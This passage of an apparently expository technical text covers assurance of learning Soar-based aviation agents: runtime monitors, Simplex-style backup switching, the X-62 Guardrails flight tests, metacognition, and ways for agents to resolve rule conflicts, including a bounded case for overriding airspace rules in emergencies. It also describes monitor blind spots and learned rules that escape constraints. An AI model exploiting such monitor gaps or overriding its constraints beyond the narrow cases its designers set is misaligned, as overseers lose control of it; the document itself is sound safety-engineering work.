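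The bounds also have to hold inside Soar. The designer would have to prohibit silence in the safety-critical range or switch chunking off. Marking "warn" as the best operator is not enough, because a new chunk could override the mark.

Checking again after each change allows the most learning, and it may be practical for the drone, since a 21-second check is short compared with an eight-minute wait. But Soar uses a chunk as soon as it forms, so the drone could act on a bad rule before the check had finished. It would be safer to let the agent learn in simulation or between flights and to add a new rule only after it passes the check. The check also covers only the listed requirements, so a rule that kept the drone over a town for 90 seconds could pass all six of the published ones.

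Numeric preferences change with every reward, but a bound can cover all their values at once, which avoids rechecking them after each change. Engineers can combine the approaches, for example by bounding the preferences and rechecking any new rules. Ellis and colleagues cite DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which pairs proofs at design time with monitoring in operation. The monitoring could catch learned behaviour that the proofs did not cover.

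Bounding suits the copilot best, but whoever sets the ranges must decide which missed warnings are tolerable. The agent should be able to learn to stay silent about an error only if missing a warning at that level is acceptable. If a 3.3% chance of missing one in 100 cases is too high, that error belongs in the range where a fixed rule always produces a warning. The 2025 study starts level 2 at an error value of 9, but it does not explain how dangerous an error of that size is for an aircraft among tall buildings.

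## Monitoring the agent while it runs

Bounding the copilot's learning and rechecking the drone's new rules both rely on a model, and a real flight may differ from the model. Runtime verification checks the flight itself. A program called a runtime monitor observes the system as it runs and checks its behavior against a formal property. The monitor does not need a complete model of the agent, the aircraft or the pilot. However, it can show only whether the current flight has broken the property so far, while nuXmv can prove that no run of a model breaks it.

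*Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems in a Model Based Engineering Context* (Nolan, Fifarek and Hoffman, 2016) lists checks during operation as a third kind of evidence, alongside proof and testing. It ends with the question "If we can't formally prove or test can we bound?" *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking the three by deriving monitors from verified properties and using test results to set the alarm thresholds.

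### A requirement as a small automaton

Suppose the copilot must inform the pilot within three decision cycles of a sensor alert. In temporal logic, where X means "at the next step", the requirement is

G (alert → (informed ∨ X informed ∨ XX informed ∨ XXX informed))

Without the deadline, a monitor could no more establish a violation than a test could. With it, five states are enough:

| State | If the pilot gets the warning | If the pilot does not |
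|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | "3 left" if there is an alert, otherwise clear |
| 3 left | clear | 2 left |
| 2 left | clear | 1 left |
| 1 left | clear | violated |
| violated | violated | violated |

In the short trace below, the copilot answers the first alert in time but not the second:

| Cycle | Alert | Pilot informed | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | clear |
| 2 | yes | no | 3 left |
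| 3 | no | no | 2 left |
| 4 | no | yes | clear |
| 5 | yes | no | 3 left |
| 6 | no | no | 2 left |
| 7 | no | no | 1 left |
| 8 | no | no | violated |

An automaton that monitors a deadline of *N* cycles needs *N* + 2 states, whether the agent has 15 rules or 1,700. If a second alert arrives before the pilot is warned about the first, the automaton keeps counting from the first, because its deadline is earlier. The copilot has three sensors, and a warning about GPS should not clear an alert about the lidar, so each sensor needs its own automaton.

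A deadline counted in decision cycles may never expire. If the rules get stuck in an endless proposal phase, Soar completes no more cycles, so the count stops at "2 left" while the pilot waits. A monitor with its own clock and a deadline in seconds would detect the stall.

The monitor also reports the violation only in cycle 8, too late to warn the pilot by the deadline. An engineer could instead have the monitor display a plain warning of its own whenever it reaches "1 left". As long as the display works, the pilot gets a warning on time whatever the agent does.

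### Commands, operators and goals

The simplest monitors check only the agent's outputs. SAE International's *Air Force tests fully autonomous UAS control system* (2018) describes one from Johns Hopkins University that checks the commands an AI computer sends to a drone's autopilot. In three days of tests with a hand-launched drone, the monitor could redirect the aircraft to a safe area when it approached a virtual border. Such a monitor works for a Soar agent, a neural network or a person, because it does not depend on how they choose their commands.

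A monitor can also read the operator a Soar agent has selected. The agent selects an operator before applying it and sending any output, so the monitor can flag "takeoff" during an open sensor alert before any command leaves the agent. Operators and goals also help to interpret commands. For example, full throttle is normal during a takeoff or an aborted landing but suspicious during a final touchdown.

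However, selecting an operator doesn't guarantee its effect. The copilot may select report-sensor while the Java program fails to show the message, so the monitor for the three-cycle deadline should read the display. Also, once Soar learns a chunk that makes a subgoal unnecessary, it no longer selects the operators in that subgoal, and a monitor that expects them will raise a false alarm. A monitor that took its expected goals from the trees of behavior bounding would do the same.

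A monitor can also check whether the mission can still be completed after a command. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a high-level command still allows a vehicle to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar check might have helped TacAir-Soar's agents in RoadRunner, which fought so much that they didn't reach their targets.

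### Handing over to a trusted backup

Runtime assurance combines monitoring with the ability to intervene. An untrusted controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks for danger, and a switching rule can pass control to a simpler, verified backup. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the backup takes over if the main controller's actions may lead to unsafe behaviour, and returns control once the system is safe and stable.

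The standards organisation ASTM turned this design into an aviation standard, F3269. According to NASA slides, the standard grew out of the agency's work on drones with several monitors. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, dropped that restriction.

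In the standard's terms, the untrusted part is the complex function and the backup is the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to write the second edition, explain that the monitor, switch and backup must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's job demands, but the complex function itself need not. Wherever the complex function operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid operation there.

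This arrangement suits an agent that learns. If the backup can always keep an air taxi above a certain altitude, the proof does not depend on the agent's rules, so a new chunk cannot invalidate it. But the arrangement protects only what the backup can restore. An autopilot can enforce a minimum altitude by leveling off, but it cannot give good advice about which sensor to trust.

### Why the switch must come before the limit

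Suppose an air taxi must stay above 150 metres and is descending at 10 metres per second. The monitor, the switch and the backup together need 1.5 seconds to respond. The backup then reduces the descent rate by 2 metres per second every second. If the switch happened at 150 metres, the aircraft would lose 15 metres during the delay and another 25 before levelling off, and would reach 110 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch at

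floor + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + margin

where *v* is the descent rate, *t* the delay and *a* the rate at which the backup slows the descent. With a margin of 10 metres for altimeter error, the formula gives:

| Descent rate | Lost during the delay | Lost while levelling off | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7.5 m | 6.25 m | about 174 m |
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 25 m | 200 m |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 100 m | 290 m |

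A fixed threshold of 200 metres would be too low for a steep descent and unnecessarily high for a gentle one.

The formula also assumes that the descent does not get steeper during the delay. If the agent is still pushing the nose down and the descent rate rises by 2 metres per second every second, the rate reaches 13 metres per second before the backup responds. The aircraft loses about 60 metres in total, so a switch at 200 metres leaves it about 10 metres below the floor. To be safe, the monitor must allow for the worst command the agent could give during the delay.

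Returning control to the agent also requires a margin. If the agent regained control as soon as the aircraft climbed past 200 metres, it could immediately descend again, and the two controllers would alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Requiring the aircraft to reach, say, 230 metres before the agent takes over again would reduce this.

The monitor must intervene while the backup can still recover, so a more cautious backup restricts the agent more. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for mobile robots by choosing between several backups and working out during operation where each can recover. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults. In a rare test of runtime assurance on an imitator, it also protected a controller trained to copy recorded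 behaviour (behavioural cloning).

### Flight tests on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safety system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In five flights in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup instead of switching between them:

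command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, began at once. It uses the prediction to calculate a safety margin *h*, which is zero when only the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits. The backup's share of control is *λ* = e^(−*βh*), where *β* is a constant the engineers choose. If *β* is 1, the backup has 5% of control at a margin of 3, 61% at 0.5 and full control at zero.

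In the altitude test, the pilot tried to push the aircraft above 22,700 feet and below 18,700 feet, but it stayed between those limits and the pilot always kept some control. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails capped the commanded g-force, and the aircraft responded in a more complex way than the model predicted. The aircraft also bounced gently near the altitude limits, and Guardrails began to intervene relatively far above the lower limit.

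Fourteen successes could at best rule out failure rates above about 20%, so the case for Guardrails depends mainly on its mathematical proof. That proof applies to a simplified aircraft, a point mass with no wind. It also requires the pilot's command to vary continuously with the aircraft's state. A Soar rule with a threshold, such as the takeoff rule's 0.9, can make a command jump, so an engineer would have to deal with such jumps before applying the proof to a Soar agent.

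Singletary and colleagues also intend Guardrails for AI pilots, but these flights tested it only with a person. When an AI flew the X-62A, the aircraft used an older system of "safety trips". The Air Current reports that this system dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. According to Edwards Air Force Base, safety pilots aboard could disconnect the AI but did not need to.

### False alarms, blind spots and missing backups

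Even a very accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. Suppose it checks the aircraft every second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. A one-hour flight has 3,600 checks, so 10,000 such flights would produce about 360 false alarms. If real danger arises on only one of those flights, nearly every intervention is unnecessary, and each takes control from the agent mid-task. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but leave less time to respond to real danger.

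A monitor's blind spots are harder to measure. The guardrails did not limit the aircraft's pitch or the wing's angle to the airflow, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. A monitor can also fail together with the agent if both use the same data. For example, if GPS and lidar drift together, a monitor that compares them is no better than the copilot at detecting the error. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicating a component doesn't protect against a design fault that both copies share, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors.

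*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Pollack and colleagues, 2020) argues that no list of monitored limits will ever be complete. People invent new things and use systems in new places, and several events that the designers overlooked can happen at once.

Sometimes the monitor correctly detects a problem but the backup has no safe action. If an air taxi's engines fail, a backup that levels off cannot hold the altitude. If all three position sensors disagree, there is no reliable one to switch to. The standard's remedy is to forbid operation in such conditions, but this works only if the aircraft can avoid them in advance, for example by staying within reach of a landing place.

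Two monitors may also trigger opposite actions, such as a climb to avoid the ground and a descent to avoid another aircraft. The standard requires a clear order of priority but lets the designer choose it. The NASA slides suggest that protecting human life should sometimes take priority over the vehicle's safety. Flight tests that began in May 2017 included conflicts between monitors for obstacles, no-fly zones and the ground, according to other NASA slides.

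### A person as the monitor

Test programmes for autonomous vehicles commonly rely on a human safety pilot to handle whatever the automatic monitors miss. One of the designs that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, a machine-learning autopilot, has an automatic backup as its first layer of protection and a pilot as its second. The pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

A person can recognise dangers that no engineer wrote down, but needs time to do so. The automatic system takes 1.5 seconds to notice the air taxi's descent and respond. If a pilot takes 5 seconds, the recovery from a descent at 20 metres per second must begin at 360 metres instead of 290. A fighter pilot may not be able to respond at all. Singletary and colleagues note that hard manoeuvres can make pilots lose consciousness, which is one reason F-16s have an automatic system to avoid hitting the ground.

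The X-62A's safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI, which is good evidence about how the AI performed on those flights. But it doesn't measure how quickly the pilots would have noticed a failure. A pilot who has seen hundreds of false alarms also has reason to doubt the next alarm.

Some designs therefore let the monitor act by itself while keeping the person informed. Ancel (2022) describes a NASA drone monitor that can select a contingency plan and change the autopilot's mode, and that reports its detections and decisions to the remote pilot. In flight tests described by Ancel (2024), such commands directed the aircraft in response to hazards. Understanding a decision already in progress takes the pilot less time than discovering the hazard, though the pilot may still disagree with the decision.

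### An agent that monitors itself

An external monitor cannot easily tell that an agent is unsure of something it has just remembered. The agent could use that information itself if its architecture made it available. Reasoning about one's own thinking is known as metacognition, and Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, suggest three additions that would support it:

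- *Process-state buffers* would show in working memory how each part of the architecture is doing, for example whether a memory retrieval failed or how certain its result is.
- *Episodic memory* would let the agent recall what it did and thought earlier.
- *Hypothetical states* would let it reason about past or possible situations without confusing them with the present one.

Soar already has much of what is needed to monitor an agent while it runs. Its impasses signal problems in choosing an operator, its subgoals can hold hypothetical states, and it has an episodic memory. ACT-R's buffers show whether a retrieval succeeded, but it has no equivalent signal when it fails to choose a rule.

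In one of the proposal's examples, a one-armed robot putting away leftovers closes the refrigerator after each item and opens it again for the next. When its instructor asks it to do better, the robot recalls the episode, notices the repetition and learns to leave the door open while items remain. The copilot might similarly notice that it had recalled a landing limit with low confidence, and ask the pilot to confirm it.

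These are worked examples, not experiments. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) notes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to add metacognition to the model. A second paper by the proposal's four authors, *Unified, Comprehensive Metacognition within the Common Model of Cognition* (2026), appears in Soar's list of publications. But working models are still scarce, according to *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026).

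Even if self-monitoring worked, it could not replace an external monitor, because it would share the agent's decision cycle and working memory, and would stall if the cycle did. The 2025 proposal also leaves the agent unable to read its own rules, so it could notice a bad decision but not find the rule responsible. Self-monitoring is better suited to prompting the agent to ask for help or think again.

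### Events outside the agent's design

Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, ask how an agent could recognise a situation that its designers never considered. They distinguish three kinds, with examples from driving:

| What the agent lacks | Example | What it can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with this combination of familiar features | A car trained at speeds below 100 mph has to drive much faster | None of its known actions clearly applies |
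| A feature that matters | A lane-following system meets snow for the first time | Something in the camera image is unfamiliar |
| The ability to perceive the danger | A car near a volcano cannot tell lava from rock | Nothing that separates the danger from an ordinary obstacle |

The agent has to survive its first encounter with a new kind of emergency, respond as quickly as the situation demands, continue its mission if possible, and do better next time. Wray and colleagues argue that a fixed fallback cannot do all of this. A drone that always returns to base abandons its mission and learns nothing, and its designers still had to foresee when it should turn back. Some robots try to make a new plan and use a fallback if they run out of time. This comes closer, but a time limit set in advance may not suit the emergency.

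Their alternative borrows from theories of human emotion, in which people quickly appraise how new, urgent or controllable a situation is. An agent could use similar appraisals to choose how it makes a decision. It might explore if a situation is new but not urgent, and take the quickest safe action if it is both new and threatening. Wray and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not implemented it. Appraisal also offers little help with the lava, because the agent cannot appraise a difference that its sensors do not detect.

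Their requirements leave out the advantage that engineers can verify a fixed fallback in advance. The two approaches can work together. The agent could use appraisals to choose its response, and an external monitor could switch to a verified backup if that response brought the aircraft too close to a limit.

*Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) tests a narrower version of the idea with FoolMeTwice, an agent that detects surprises and forms hypotheses about the unknown events behind them. In simulations, the agent carried out its plans significantly more efficiently with this learning than without it. But the learning helps only after a surprise, and an air taxi must also keep its passengers safe during the first one.

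## Constraints inside the agent's own reasoning

An external monitor, such as the one from Johns Hopkins University, can keep a drone out of a forbidden area even if the drone's agent has no record of the area. But the agent then can't plan around the area, so it may choose a route that the monitor will interrupt. The alternative is to store the rule in the agent's own memory, where the agent can use it to choose goals and routes, as a pilot would.

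The difference matters most when a rule conflicts with something more important. Suppose a cargo drone with a remote pilot has fuel for nine minutes. The nearest permitted airfield is 20 minutes away, and a landing strip five minutes away lies in prohibited airspace. If the drone doesn't land on the strip, it will come down without power in a suburb. A border monitor would turn it away from the strip. A human pilot might land there, since, as Dennis, Fisher and colleagues note in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, people expect a pilot to disregard the Rules of the Air if necessary to save lives.

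### Three ways to write the rule

The simplest way to keep a Soar agent out of the zone is to omit the forbidden operator. If every rule that proposes a landing site requires the site to be outside prohibited airspace, the agent never considers the strip. An engineer can confirm this by inspecting the proposal rules. However, an operator that holds a heading of 270 degrees could still take the drone into the zone, and a rule the agent learns later could propose the strip. In the fuel emergency, the agent has no landing site to propose and reaches an impasse. It can't tell the pilot about the strip, because nothing in its working memory represents the strip as an option.

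The designer can instead let the agent propose the strip and then exclude it with a preference:

```
sp {prohibit*entering*zone
   (state <state> ^operator <op> +)
   (<op> ^enters-airspace prohibited)
   -->
   (<state> ^operator <op> ~)}
```

This rule covers every operator marked as entering the zone, including any that the agent learns later. It uses a prohibit preference because a require preference could override a reject. The guarantee now depends on the marking, so the rule may not match if the map is out of date or the route prediction doesn't account for the wind. The strip remains visible as a candidate, so the agent can mention it to the pilot. But if the strip is the only candidate, Soar selects nothing, and the drone continues on its last command. Reasoning in the resulting subgoal can propose other operators, but it can't lift the prohibition while the rule matches.

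The third option is to store the constraint as information and have the agent reason about it when it forms goals and plans. The agent can then search for a route that complies and, if there is none, decide which constraint to relax. Of the three approaches, only this one gives the drone a way to use the strip. It also gives the weakest guarantee, because the agent complies only if it finds a compliant plan in time and its knowledge gives the rule enough importance.

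### From a written rule to a decision

In 2017, Scheutz wrote in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* that no cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence. In *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence* (2023), Wray, Jones and Laird set out what an agent would need in order to follow rules, laws and social norms in general.

They contrast such rules with those of Sudoku, where the player can see the whole puzzle, every rule is exact and the rules never conflict. On the road, "drive defensively" is vague, and "do not pass on the right" assumes a country that drives on the right. A driver who is supposed to stay three seconds behind the next car has to keep estimating the gap. Wray and colleagues divide compliance into five steps, which for the drone would be:

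- *Internalise the constraint.* The agent translates the written airspace rule into terms it can use.
- *Identify the context.* It works out whether the rule applies to this kind of flight.
- *Ground the constraint.* It matches "prohibited airspace" to an area on its map and finds out which routes cross it.
- *Select.* It chooses a plan, taking both the delivery and the rule into account.
- *Mitigate conflicts.* If no plan satisfies everything, it chooses one anyway or looks for new options.

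Applying a rule in the agent's reasoning can add options as well as remove them, whereas in Sudoku it can only remove them. For example, if the agent doesn't know whether the zone is active, it can propose asking someone.

Most of this is analysis, but Wray and colleagues also built a limited prototype in Soar that covers the last three steps. It turns a grounded constraint into a goal, such as keeping a car's speed below the limit, and expresses its evaluations of plans as preferences. When a car is carrying someone in a medical emergency, the speed limit and the duty to preserve life produce conflicting preferences. Soar detects this conflict as an impasse, without any extra mechanism. To resolve it, the agent must be given the knowledge that life matters more than the speed limit, which the prototype can request from a human instructor.

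### One norm, as a prohibition and as a cost

Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, tested how much the form of a constraint matters. In their simulation, a robot run by Soar patrols the edge of a warehouse. It has to visit enough edge squares within a limited number of moves, and it should not enter a square occupied by a person.

The robot plans with A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* extends the route with the lowest value of

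*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the cost so far and *h* is an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. Jones and Wray encoded the norm in two ways. As a prohibition, it makes the search skip any square with a person in it. As a cost, it adds a penalty to *g* for entering such a square.

In an easy scene, any penalty above 4 makes the robot go around people. In a hard scene, the penalty has to be above 8, and the route that avoids everyone takes 30 moves. If the limit is 29 moves, the robot can't both avoid people and complete the patrol.

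| Scene | Form of the norm | Soar decisions | Avoids people? | Completes patrol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Prohibition | 5,055 | yes | yes |
| Easy | Penalty of 2 | 587 | no | yes |
| Easy | Penalty of 9 | 5,915 | yes | yes |
| Easy | Penalty of 2, with review | 6,928 | yes | yes |
| Hard | Prohibition | 3,639 | yes, by not moving | no |
| Hard | Penalty of 5 | 1,448 | no | yes |
| Hard | Penalty of 9 | 14,654 | no | yes |
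| Hard | Prohibition, with review | 3,913 | no | yes |

With the prohibition, the robot in the hard scene found no acceptable plan and stood still. That is harmless in a warehouse, but a drone can't stop in mid-air until it finds a plan. With a penalty, the robot always found a route, but at a penalty of 9 it needed ten times as many decisions as at 5 and still disturbed someone.

The "review" in the table is a form of metacognition in which the agent relaxes the norm against disturbing people only as far as necessary. If the prohibition leaves no workable plan, the agent allows itself to disturb one person and plans again. If a plan disturbs people at a penalty of 4 or less and the robot has moves to spare, the agent raises the penalty to 5, plans again, and keeps the new plan if it still completes the patrol.

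This part is implemented, and it shows that a Soar agent can relax a rule in a controlled way, but not that the agent can judge when to do so. Jones and Wray decided in advance that the patrol mattered more than the courtesy, and chose the thresholds of 4 and 5 to suit this grid. What the robot learned through chunking also didn't carry over to similar scenes.

### The drone with nine minutes of fuel

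A designer could settle the drone's conflict with fixed priorities, with numerical weights or by having the agent ask the remote pilot. The table shows what each would do over the suburb, using the weights explained below it:

| Method | Radio link working | Radio link lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority, airspace first | Comes down in the suburb | Comes down in the suburb |
| Fixed priority, people first | Lands on the strip | Lands on the strip |
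| Numerical weights | Lands on the strip | Depends on whether the weights take the link into account |
| Ask the pilot | Follows the pilot's answer | Depends on the default |

Fixed priorities are easy to predict and don't need the link, but they ignore how large a risk is. If the drone were over farmland, with one chance in a million of hitting someone, a people-first ranking would still send it into the zone to avoid that risk.

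Weights can take the size of the risk into account. Suppose the designers assign 100 penalty points to entering the zone, 50 to losing the drone and 10,000 to injuring a person. If coming down in the suburb has a 5% chance of injuring someone, its expected penalty is 50 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 550, so the agent chooses the strip. Over farmland, where the chance of injury is 0.1%, the expected penalty is 60, and the agent stays out of the zone. The decision changes when the chance of injury reaches 0.5%, but no agent could estimate that chance precisely in an emergency.

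Losing the link could make entry more dangerous, because the pilot can't warn whoever controls the zone. If the designers raised the penalty for entry to 600 in that case, the agent would choose the suburb. If they never considered it, the agent would land on the strip as before. Either way it would act without hesitation, even though its choice depends on a number that someone may have guessed.

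Asking the pilot works well while the link is up. If the drone circles five minutes from the strip, the pilot has at most four minutes to answer, and less with a safety margin. Without the link, the pilot can't answer, and the base is too far away to return to. An agent that keeps waiting will be unable to reach the strip after four minutes, so waiting amounts to choosing the suburb. The designer therefore still needs a priority or a set of weights as a default. The operator can at least approve that default before the flight, when there is time to think.

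These methods treat entering the zone as a yes-or-no choice. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) proposes relaxing conflicting requirements as little as possible, instead of dropping the lower-priority one. Its example is a conflict between a drone's safe-landing and delivery-planning functions. For the prohibited airspace, the requirement "stay out" could become "take the shortest path to the strip and go nowhere else in the zone".

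### Conflicts that a ranking cannot settle

*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) examines what an agent must know to handle conflicts its designers did not foresee. It distinguishes three main sources of conflict. Constraints may contradict each other or involve values that have no common measure. They may be consistent in principle, but no available action satisfies them all. Or the agent may not know enough to tell what would satisfy them.

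The drone's conflict arises because it is short of fuel. With another 15 minutes' worth, it could reach the permitted airfield. Engineers can look for contradictory rules before a flight, but they can't list every situation in which consistent rules will clash. Jones and colleagues therefore focus on conflicts that arise from the situation.

They illustrate these with simulations of an autonomous ship. In one, the ship has urgent orders to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles away, the crew discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. The ship can go back at most 10 miles and still be sure of reaching port. Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a policy that weighs the rescue against the return. With suitable weights, the policy balanced the two well, but it sometimes abandoned a sailor whom the ship had already spotted. Many people would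 consider that far worse than giving up a search. A policy that never abandoned a sailor after spotting one did nearly as well overall. Similarly, it might matter for the drone whether the agent has seen people below or only knows that the area is populated.

In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the autonomous ship can protect only one. Ranking the constraints doesn't help because all four conflicts involve the same duty, so the agent has to weigh costs and benefits instead. It did better when it went to the ship where it could expect to save the most ransom than when it went to the nearest or most valuable ship. But when two ships had water cannons and the agent ignored a memo about them, it protected ships that could have defended themselves.

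Sometimes the best answer is an option that isn't in the rules. In another scenario, the ship has to inspect a drifting object and stop a pirate attack at the same time. It sends a small aerial drone, originally meant for tracking lifeboats, to mark the object with a beacon, and goes after the pirates itself.

Jones and colleagues derive seven kinds of knowledge that the agent needs from these cases. It needs to know the constraints and how people interpret them, for example as duties or as costs. It needs preferences that can depend on details such as whether the ship has spotted the sailor. It must also know what its actions can achieve outside their usual purpose, and keep its picture of the situation up to date. The last three kinds concern the decision itself: how reliable the information is, what type of conflict the agent faces, and whether a given fact or option would help resolve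 it.

Jones and colleagues argue for a list of requirements but don't present an agent that meets them. Their Python simulations compare decision policies, and they report no results for the scenario with the drifting object. They also didn't survey people about what the ship should do, so the human expectations are their own judgement. None of the ten earlier approaches they reviewed provides all seven kinds of knowledge.

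### Proving that an agent makes the most ethical choice

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues took a narrower approach that engineers can verify. They created Ethan, a programming language for agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and used it to control simulated unmanned aircraft. In normal flight, the agent follows plans that the researchers assume engineers have already verified against the Rules of the Air. If no plan applies, or the current one isn't working, the agent requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical principles it might violate.

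The agent then compares the plans by their most serious violation, and if these are equally serious, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that level. An ethical governor, like those proposed for military drones, blocks an unacceptable plan just before execution. Ethan's ranking applies earlier, while the agent is still choosing a plan, so the agent can act even when every plan violates something.

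In one scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks hitting a member of staff, and going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft. The agent turns left. In another scenario, about avoiding a collision in flight, hitting an aircraft or object ranks as worse than breaking two of the Rules of the Air. If a designer ranked the airspace rule with those two, and harm to people above all three, the fuel-starved drone would fly to the strip.

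Dennis and colleagues also studied an emergency landing (filed as "fuellow" in their code). Dennis and Fisher (2024) list four possible landing sites in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*: a field under power lines, a field with people in it, an empty public road and an empty field. A model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it can't use the empty field. The checker works directly on the program the agent will run (*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, 2026).

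*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) states the general property that the agent violates a principle only if all its other options are worse. However, according to *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the agent chooses the most ethical available plan only "to the best of its beliefs". If it wrongly believes that a field is empty, it can land on people without violating the property.

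The proof also leaves people to decide which principles to include and how to rank them. It would still hold if they got the order wrong, since the agent would follow the wrong ranking too. The paper on Ethan accidentally illustrates this. Its text gives higher numbers to worse violations, but the printed code for the brake failure does the reverse. Under the rule in the text, an agent with those numbers would drive straight into the manned aircraft.

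The labels on the plans come from outside the agent too. In the published scenarios, simple planners that the researchers wrote for each case supplied them. A label records only whether a plan might violate a principle, not how likely or serious the violation is. If the prohibited airspace surrounds an explosives store, landing there might also endanger people, but the agent will consider this only if the planner adds a label for it.

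The people affected by a system could miss such problems when reviewing its principles. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a smart home that can turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. During a fire at night, it should do both. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity. The home followed the doctrine of double effect, under which a bad effect must not be the means to a good one. Turning on the lights counted as a bad effect, and people needed the lights to find their way out, so the home did not tell them to evacuate.

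Each number and principle had looked reasonable on its own. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking specific scenarios as well as the reasoning mechanism, such as whether the home always evacuates people in a fire, day or night. For the drone, an engineer could check that it never comes down in a suburb when it can reach a landing strip, regardless of who owns the airspace.

### Is an agent that can override a rule less predictable?

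One objection is that a rule with exceptions is harder to rely on. If the drone may enter the zone when its agent sees a good enough reason, the people who guard the zone can no longer be sure it will stay out, and they have to trust the agent's reasoning.

The objection is sound as long as the drone can obey the rule without breaking another. But when the fuel runs out, the drone can't obey both "stay out of the zone" and "do not come down on people". If a designer makes both rules absolute, the agent reaches an impasse, and the drone comes down wherever its last command takes it. An explicit way to resolve the conflict makes the drone more predictable in that situation, provided the people concerned know how the conflict will be resolved.

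This reply supports a limited power to override rules, not an unlimited one. An engineer can check a short ranking in every combination of circumstances. An agent that can reinterpret its duties, find new uses for its equipment and judge the reliability of a memo, as Jones and colleagues want, would be much harder to check. A designer could therefore prohibit what must never happen, list the few constraints that may give way, and require the agent to look for a compliant plan first. For the drone, the requirement would be

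G (enter-zone → no permitted site within reach)

Learning can undermine this arrangement. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) warns that ethical governors or utility-based rules may stop working when agents learn on the job. In Soar, if the agent decides in a subgoal to enter the zone, it may store that decision as a chunk. If its reasoning never tested the fuel level, the chunk won't either, and the agent could enter the zone next time with a full tank. A prohibit preference would still block the chunk, but it can't be used for a constraint that is meant to allow exceptions. Soar's publication list includes a 2017 paper by Lauren Naylor and Laird on combining learning with ethical limits, *Opportunities and Challenges for Incorporating Runtime Ethical Constraints into a Learning Agent*.

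The requirement also depends on the agent's beliefs. A faulty fuel gauge or an attacker who faked a low reading could send the drone into the zone unnecessarily. An external monitor could guard against this, but it would need its own measurement of the fuel and would have to allow for the emergency. Otherwise it would turn the drone away from the strip and back over the suburb.

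## Certifying an agent by the standards for software or for pilots

Aviation rules let a pilot decide whether to enter prohibited airspace in an emergency. An agent allowed to make that decision can't fly among other aircraft until a regulator accepts evidence that it will decide well. Regulators know how to approve aircraft software and how to license pilots, but they rely on very different evidence for each.

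### Approving software and licensing pilots

Makers of aircraft software mostly follow a guideline called DO-178C. They write requirements, develop a design and code from them, and test the code against them. They also keep records linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* explains that the guideline has five levels, A to E. The more harm a failure could cause, the more work is required.

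At the strictest level, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The copilot's takeoff rule has three conditions: the state is named takeoff, the flight mode is vertical and the throttle is below 0.9. Four tests are enough. All three conditions hold in the first test, and a different one fails in each of the others.

But the compiled program is Soar itself, and the copilot's rules are data that it reads, so tests could exercise every line of Soar without revealing anything about the copilot. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, make the same point about neural networks, whose knowledge is in their weights. They expect rule-based reasoning to fit the guideline badly too. An engineer could measure coverage of the rules instead, but the four tests above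 could still omit a throttle of exactly 0.9, for which the copilot had no rule.

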